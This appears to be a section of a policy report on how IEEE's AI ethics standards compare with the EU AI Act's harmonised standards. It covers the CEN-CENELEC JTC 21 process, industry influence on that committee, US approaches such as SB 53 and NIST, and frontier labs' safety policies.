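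Two experts reviewed each document separately, using the same questionnaire, then met to agree on scores. A score of 1 means that a document fully covers an article of the law in the best possible detail. The score is roughly breadth multiplied by depth, so a document that covers three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would get:

> 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

Four of the documents scored as follows. A dash means that the experts gave no score, usually because the document barely covered the subject.

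| Requirement in the draft Act | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7001 (draft) | IEEE 7003 (draft) | IEEE 7010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency to users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |
| Quality management | – | – | – | 0.12 |

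The experts advised readers not to rely on the scores alone. For example, the draft Act covered bias under several articles rather than in one of its own, so a good standard on bias could earn only moderate scores.

They liked IEEE 7000 because it deals with a particular product and produces requirements an auditor can trace, whereas the main ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk deals with risks to the organisation and contains little an auditor could check. But IEEE 7000 concentrates on the early stages of design and leaves the choice of values to the company, while the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission wanted established methods and found the upper levels of IEEE 7001 too ambitious.

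Soler Garrido and colleagues gave their strongest recommendation to the draft of IEEE 7003, on bias. They urged European standardisers to look for ways to use it, because the specification ISO and IEC had started on the same subject contained "little more than an outline".

IEEE's head start did not last, as its finished standard is dated 2024, the same year ISO and IEC completed their specification. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, reports that the European committee approved the ISO/IEC specification. IEEE thus got a detailed citation and official advice to reuse its work, but the committee adopted a competing text on bias.

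### Why the Act's standards come from CEN and CENELEC

European law also puts IEEE at a disadvantage, because the European Commission requests harmonised standards from three recognised organisations and IEEE is not one of them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the three as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. For the AI Act, the Commission chose CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

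A harmonised standard gains legal effect in stages. The Commission requests the standard, and the committee drafts it. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, collect comments and vote. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company which follows the standard meets the matching part of the law. A company may choose another method, but it must itself show that the method is good enough. Many will follow the standard because that is easier, so the standard comes close to the "required" grade while remaining voluntary.

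IEEE can still contribute indirectly through ISO and IEC, whose long-standing agreements with CEN and CENELEC make it easy to turn an international standard into a European one. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022, so JTC 21 could adopt it from them. IEEE also cooperates with the European bodies in some ways, such as joint workshops, but Soler Garrido and colleagues described a similar arrangement for adopting IEEE standards only as a possibility.

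People also carry ideas between the organisations. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE argued for grading AI systems in the way the Joint Specification later did, and in early 2025 he was chairing JTC 21. If grades appeared in a European standard, it would be hard to say whether they came from IEEE, from VDE or from him.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, could apply IEEE 7000 and show the authorities its Value Register as evidence of how it managed risks. The register might well help, but it would not give the company a presumption of conformity. The company would also need a plan for monitoring the software after sale, which the Act requires and IEEE 7000 hardly covers.

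### Where the harmonised standards stand

JTC 21 has struggled to keep up with the law. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the original deadline for the standards. The committee missed it, and the Commission issued a new request that year.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought it could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because companies may have designed products around the first version by the time the committee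 deals with an objection to it. An IEEE working group, by contrast, has to answer comments before it publishes.

The EU then postponed the high-risk duties themselves, which had been due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

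The quality management standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard still went to a final vote despite the fast track, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

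The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft, although every high-risk system must meet the requirement it supports. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public enquiry ran until 11 November 2026. The company with the recruitment software can follow a harmonised standard for its quality management, but for now it must work out for itself how to identify and reduce the risks to applicants. The postponement gives JTC 21 about a year to finish the draft before the company needs it.

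### Who sits on the committee

Companies provide much of the expertise on JTC 21, and critics think they have too much control over it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they took part or whose colleagues said so:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
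| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. More than half worked for European corporations, most of which had only one representative.

The Observatory found most of these people through LinkedIn because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. There is at least one possible reason, since a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21 and a civil servant cannot. The Commission put the real number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies would depend on the 57 people whom the Observatory did not find:

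> None of the 57 from business: 78 ÷ 200 = 39%
> All of the 57 from business: 135 ÷ 200 ≈ 68%

In its written answers, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry representatives were in the majority on JTC 21, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society had more experts on the committee than was usual for safety rules, and that several Commission officials followed the work to keep the standards in line with the Act.

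The Observatory asked CEN and CENELEC for a list of participants, but they did not provide one. Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, pointed out that the committee had taken the unusual step of publishing a dashboard of its projects. He also conceded that large corporations typically have more resources than nonprofits, even when the nonprofits mobilise everything they can. The committee has set up a task group on inclusiveness to help other groups take part.

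A multinational can also have more influence than a head count shows, because experts join through national bodies and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make the same point, and added that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending the same company's comments. The national committees also lean towards industry. On the British one, two of 89 members came from civil society.

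IEEE's disclosure rules would at least expose some of this, whereas under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants are not supposed to reveal who else attends or whom they represent. But the line manager problem could also arise at IEEE, because its cap on interest categories does not apply to employers.

A group can have many members on a committee without controlling its decisions. The best test of this so far is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An expert told the Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the Act. The standard's international editor worked for Microsoft and also edited the European project. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products.

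The two texts also define risk differently, ISO/IEC 42001 as risk to the organisation and the Act as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the first definition, the maker of the recruitment software could weigh unfair treatment of applicants against its own lost sales. The Commission confirmed that, for this reason, ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act.

JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, so the companies did not get the simple adoption they wanted. The dispute still delayed the start of work by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's sources suspected, without offering direct evidence, that companies had wanted the delay.

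Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and a co-author named Shaw propose putting the Commission in charge of politically disputed digital standards, in the form of "common specifications", according to the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make an accountable public body responsible for decisions about rights. But the Commission would still need technical advice, and much of it would come from the same companies.

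A campaign group, apparently the Observatory judging by the details of the case, also complained about the secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure greater openness at the bodies that write the standards.

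### California and NIST

US law gives standards a looser role. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law names no particular standard, so it does not require developers to follow any society's standard. A lab could discuss an IEEE standard, but it could equally discuss ISO/IEC 42001 or practices that the labs have agreed among themselves.

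At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on standards for AI agents in 2026. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. IEEE's standards qualify, which gives the society a more direct way to influence US policy than EU policy. But IEEE would need a suitable standard, and the *Safer Agentic AI* framework is not an IEEE standard.

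IEEE has also worked to make its documents easier to find. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance* reports that its standards are part of the International AI Standards Exchange, where policymakers and developers can look them up. A listing there counts as a citation but does not show that anyone has used the standards.

### What the labs took up

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. This shows a leading lab adopting a formal AI standard, but the standard comes from ISO and IEC, not from an engineering society. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, such as its policies, responsibilities and risk assessment procedures, and does not show that a particular model is safe.

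The certificate may not have changed much inside the company either. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, three months before ISO and IEC published the standard, so many of the procedures the auditor examined would probably have existed without it. To show a larger effect, Anthropic would have to identify something it changed in order to pass the audit.

The labs' own safety policies influence which models they release more directly than the societies' norms do, and the main ideas in those policies came from elsewhere. Anthropic's 2023 policy set AI safety levels modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Safety cases came largely from British regulators and safety engineers. The labs also develop shared practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI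 founded in 2023. The Forum can publish guidance without an open ballot, so it can move faster than IEEE, but outsiders have no vote and no right to a written answer to their comments.

The AI Act has not forced the labs to look to the societies for guidance on their models. The high-risk standards apply to systems with a particular use, such as recruitment software, and the EU arranged a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The Commission received 430 submissions, but Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model providers got workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend.

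The labs' policies do resemble the advice in IEEE's 2016 chapter on superintelligence in one respect. They now set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, much like the chapter's review triggers. But Paul Christiano, who sat on the committee that wrote the chapter, later founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team, which became METR, helped develop the first policies of this kind. The idea could easily have reached the labs through him and his colleagues even if IEEE had never published it.
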